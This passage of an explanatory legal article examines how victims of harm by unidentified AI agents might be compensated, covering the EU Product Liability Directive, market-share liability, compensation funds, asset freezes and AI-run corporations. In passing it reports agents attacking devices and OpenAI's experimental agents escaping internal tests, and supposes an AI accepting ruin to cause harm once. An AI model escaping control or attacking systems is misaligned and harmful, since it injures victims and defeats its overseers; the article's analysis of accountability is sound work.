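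The complaint also names as defendants "Does 1-100," placeholders for people or companies that the state can't yet identify. A private victim can sue an unknown operator in the same way and then ask the court for subpoenas. California generally gives the victim three years to find the defendant and deliver the lawsuit. Filing early can preserve a claim during the search, but nobody pays if the search fails.

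### The EU's new rules on defective products

In the European Union, the family may be able to get compensation without looking for the operator. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes businesses strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product.

The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Products launched earlier stay under a directive from 1985. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December outside both the old rules and the new ones. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap.

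Suppose the family bought a new thermostat in Germany after the rules took effect. They have to prove that the thermostat was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after its sale. If poor security let the agent in, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the unknown operator, because the directive doesn't allow this when a defect and another person's act together cause the damage.

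#### Which business is responsible

The recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat AI providers as manufacturers, whether their software runs on a device or in the cloud. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer. If an AI model is a defective component of a product, its developer can be liable alongside the product's manufacturer. Either may then have to pay the full amount and recover a share from the other.

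If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, they can claim against a company that provides at least two services such as storing, packing or sending the product.

If the family can't identify any of these businesses in the EU, they can ask the shop. The shop then has one month to name one of them or the supplier it bought the thermostat from. If it doesn't, it is liable itself. The same rule covers an online marketplace if it leads an ordinary consumer to believe that it supplies the product itself or controls the seller. This gives shops a good reason to know where their products come from. But the rule only helps the family find businesses in the supply chain, so they still wouldn't learn who ran the agent that attacked the thermostat.

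#### Getting the evidence

The manufacturer may be the only one with the technical records that show what went wrong. If the family presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the family shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The company can try to disprove either presumption. These rules greatly help people who can't examine an AI system themselves, but only once they have a company to sue.

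The time limits also allow for slow investigations. The family has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and which business is responsible. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear.

#### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive doesn't cover property people use exclusively for work, or data they use even partly for work. It also excludes purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination.

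Even if the new rules had been in force, these limits would have excluded most of the incidents involving agents in 2026. Hugging Face is a company, as are many victims of hacking. Shambaugh's complaint was about his reputation. If an agent sends someone's savings to a fraudster, that person loses money but suffers no injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive doesn't change that. People may still have claims under contract law or ordinary negligence.

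The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a free agent program is not liable under it. A company that builds the program into a commercial product is liable for the program's defects. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to an open-weight model that a large company gives away. The company may be acting commercially if, for example, it collects users' personal data in return, and some open-weight licences may be too restrictive to count as open source.

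Companies also have a defence if they never put the product on the market or into service. This may protect companies whose experimental models escape during internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, has called for a liability law that covers testing and development.

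The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members wanted a new law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets safety duties and fines, and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

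Each country must also write the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). One private party usually can't sue another under a directive until national law implements it, so an Austrian family with a new thermostat might have to rely on the old rules for a while.

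### When the victim knows only a group of suspects

Sometimes a victim knows that one of several parties did the harm but can't prove which. In 1948, California's Supreme Court heard a case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man at the same time. A pellet hit his eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his. The same rule could work for AI if, say, two companies had both carelessly run agents at the same hospital on the same night. It wouldn't work for a long list of suspects, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

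The same court went further in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories in 1980. Judith Sindell developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, often using the same formula, and the daughters who fell ill decades later usually couldn't find out which one had supplied their mothers. The court let Sindell sue a group of companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

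Suppose the damage is $100,000 and three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. They pay $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. If the third firm has gone bankrupt or is beyond the court's reach, the victim recovers only $80,000, because California's courts later made clear that each firm pays only its own share. The courts could instead have made the other two firms cover the full $100,000, by paying $62,500 and $37,500.

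Dividing damages by market share makes more sense over many cases than in a single case, where it looks unfair because two of the three firms did the victim no harm. If 1,000 people suffer the same injury, a firm that sold half the pills probably caused about 500 of the injuries. Paying half the damages to all 1,000 people costs the firm the same as paying those 500 people in full.

That argument works only if every firm's product is equally dangerous, and AI models aren't. Suppose agents cause 100 untraced incidents that each do $100,000 of damage:

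| Firm | Market share | Incidents its model caused | Damage its model caused | What the firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with strong safeguards | 50% | 5 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| B, with average safeguards | 30% | 15 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| C, with almost none | 20% | 80 | $8 million | $2 million |

Firm A, the most careful, pays ten times the damage its model caused, while Firm C, the most careless, pays only a quarter of the damage its own caused. Firm C would have little reason to improve, and Firm A might doubt that its care was worthwhile.

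It would also be hard to define the market. A court could count customers, revenue or the amount of text each model produces, and the shares would differ greatly depending on the measure. A free open-weight model has no sales, and thousands of people may have modified it. The harm also depends on the operator, whereas DES could injure patients even when doctors used it as directed. New York's highest court refused in 2001 to apply market-share liability to handguns, partly because guns aren't interchangeable and investigators can often identify the maker of the one used.

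The Sindell rule could still be useful for AI in one way. A company escapes liability by proving that its product wasn't involved, so model providers would have a reason to keep records and search them properly. But a provider's report that it found nothing would prove little. Market-share liability is only a precedent for AI so far, and its poor fit gives courts good reason not to apply it.

### Compensation funds

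A fund can pay a victim without anyone establishing which company or person was responsible. Britain has had one for victims of untraced drivers for decades. If a driver injures someone and disappears, the victim can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers must finance. They pass the cost on to their customers, so insured drivers pay for these claims.

The victim still has to show that a driver was probably at fault. The bureau investigates each claim and restricts those for property damage, because anyone could blame an invented driver for a scratched door. If the driver turns up later, the bureau can try to recover the money.

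Oil spills offer another precedent. International funds, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, can compensate people for pollution even if nobody identifies the tanker, as long as there is proof that the oil came from one. Britain's publicly funded scheme for victims of violent crime can also pay someone whose attacker the police never find.

A fund for harm by AI agents could collect money from model providers and cloud companies. It would have to decide what counts as proof that an agent was involved. A thermostat's log might show a series of strange commands, but a human hacker could have sent them. The simplest solution would be to cover harm by any unidentified hacker, but then these companies would pay for a lot of harm that had nothing to do with AI.

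A fund does almost nothing to deter the missing operator, who pays nothing. It may not deter model providers much either. Suppose each provider contributes in proportion to its revenue, and one with 2% of the industry's revenue causes $1 million of untraced damage. Its contribution goes up by only $20,000. If preventing the damage would have cost the provider $100,000, it saved $80,000 by not preventing it.

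The fund could charge more to providers that keep poor records or ignore complaints. It could also pay less to victims who took no basic precautions, although that would be harsh on people who don't understand computers. Perhaps it would help deterrence most by collecting information. A fund that had received claims from all the victims of OpenAI's agents in 2026 might have noticed the pattern.

The Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to set up funds for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable business is insolvent, preferably without using public money. It doesn't require these funds or mention untraced agents, so a fund for victims of such agents is still only an idea, though it has good precedents.

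Many victims already have something similar in their own insurance. The family's home insurer may pay for burst pipes without caring who turned off the heating. A business's cover can depend on who attacked it. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude some losses from major state-backed attacks. An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a business may be better off if nobody can establish who attacked it.

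### Freezing an agent's money

A court or company can reach the computers an agent rents or the money it moves. A bank can stop a suspicious payment without knowing who is behind it, and a cloud company can shut down a server. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks must already do with theirs.

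Courts can also freeze assets before anyone identifies the owner. In 2019, hackers extorted about $950,000 in bitcoin from a Canadian insurance company, whose insurer paid. Investigators traced most of the bitcoin to an account at the exchange Bitfinex, and an English court froze it with an injunction against "persons unknown". The same approach could work if the thermostat agent demanded a ransom, but not if it only caused damage and disappeared.

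Under maritime law, someone with a claim against a ship can ask a court to arrest it, and the court can eventually sell it to pay the claim. The owner usually comes forward and offers security to get the ship back. Freezing a valuable account might lead an agent's operator to come forward in the same way, but an operator who would lose more by doing so than the account is worth would probably abandon the account.

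Hadfield and colleagues propose stronger versions for AI. Agents would have to meet certain conditions before making payments, some kinds of transaction would be banned, and financial firms would have procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They warn that overly strict rules could push agents into less regulated systems, especially cryptocurrencies, where there may be no identity check and no way to reverse a payment.

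They suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse to use unregulated currencies without a person's explicit instruction. This could stop an agent from moving into cryptocurrency on its own, but a malicious operator could still give the instruction or use a model without that training. They don't recommend starting with identity checks across the whole economy, because these would be burdensome and hard to apply consistently.

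A mistaken freeze can also hurt an innocent customer, who may be unable to pay staff or rent. English courts therefore usually require anyone seeking a freezing order to promise to compensate people it wrongly harms. A victim who isn't rich may not be able to make that promise.

### Making the agent a legal person

If an agent were a legal person, a victim could sue it directly and collect from its assets. This already works for companies, which can own property and pay damages even though they have no body. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that lawmakers consider a similar status for some robots.

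*How to Count AIs* proposes an AI-run company, called an "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, that could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The AI manager that held the company's digital certificate could give other agents limited powers. A court could hold the human owners responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The article also argues that A-corps would give AIs a reason to obey the law. Whatever an AI wants to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. The AIs in charge would therefore try to avoid harming people, even if they didn't care about the law, and would be careful about which other agents they trusted. Badly run A-corps would eventually run out of money.

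This argument is weaker for an A-corp with little to lose. If it owns $10,000 and does $1 million of damage, the victim can collect at most 1% of the loss, and the threat of a second lawsuit won't deter it. An AI that needs to cause harm only once to achieve its goal might also accept losing everything.

According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law to create legal persons of this kind, and the country's congress was considering it in August 2026. In July, Delaware, where many American companies are registered, proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Hadfield and colleagues doubt that personhood is necessary, because courts can already use tort law, property law and ordinary companies to hold people accountable for what agents do.

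They also warn that owners could use an agent with its own legal identity to escape liability. The owners of an ordinary company usually lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does. In a 1966 New York case, a man named Carlton had divided his taxi business into ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000. One of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian. The state's highest court held that splitting up the business this way was not enough by itself to make Carlton pay personally. Someone with a thousand agents could put each one in its own A-corp even more cheaply.

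The A-corp proposal would hold careless owners responsible, but this only partly answers the objection because the victim would have to prove carelessness, as in an ordinary negligence claim. Lawmakers could instead require each A-corp to have enough assets or insurance to cover the harm it might do. If the A-corp with $10,000 also had $1 million of insurance, the victim could recover the whole loss, and the insurer would have a good reason to check what the agent could do before covering it.
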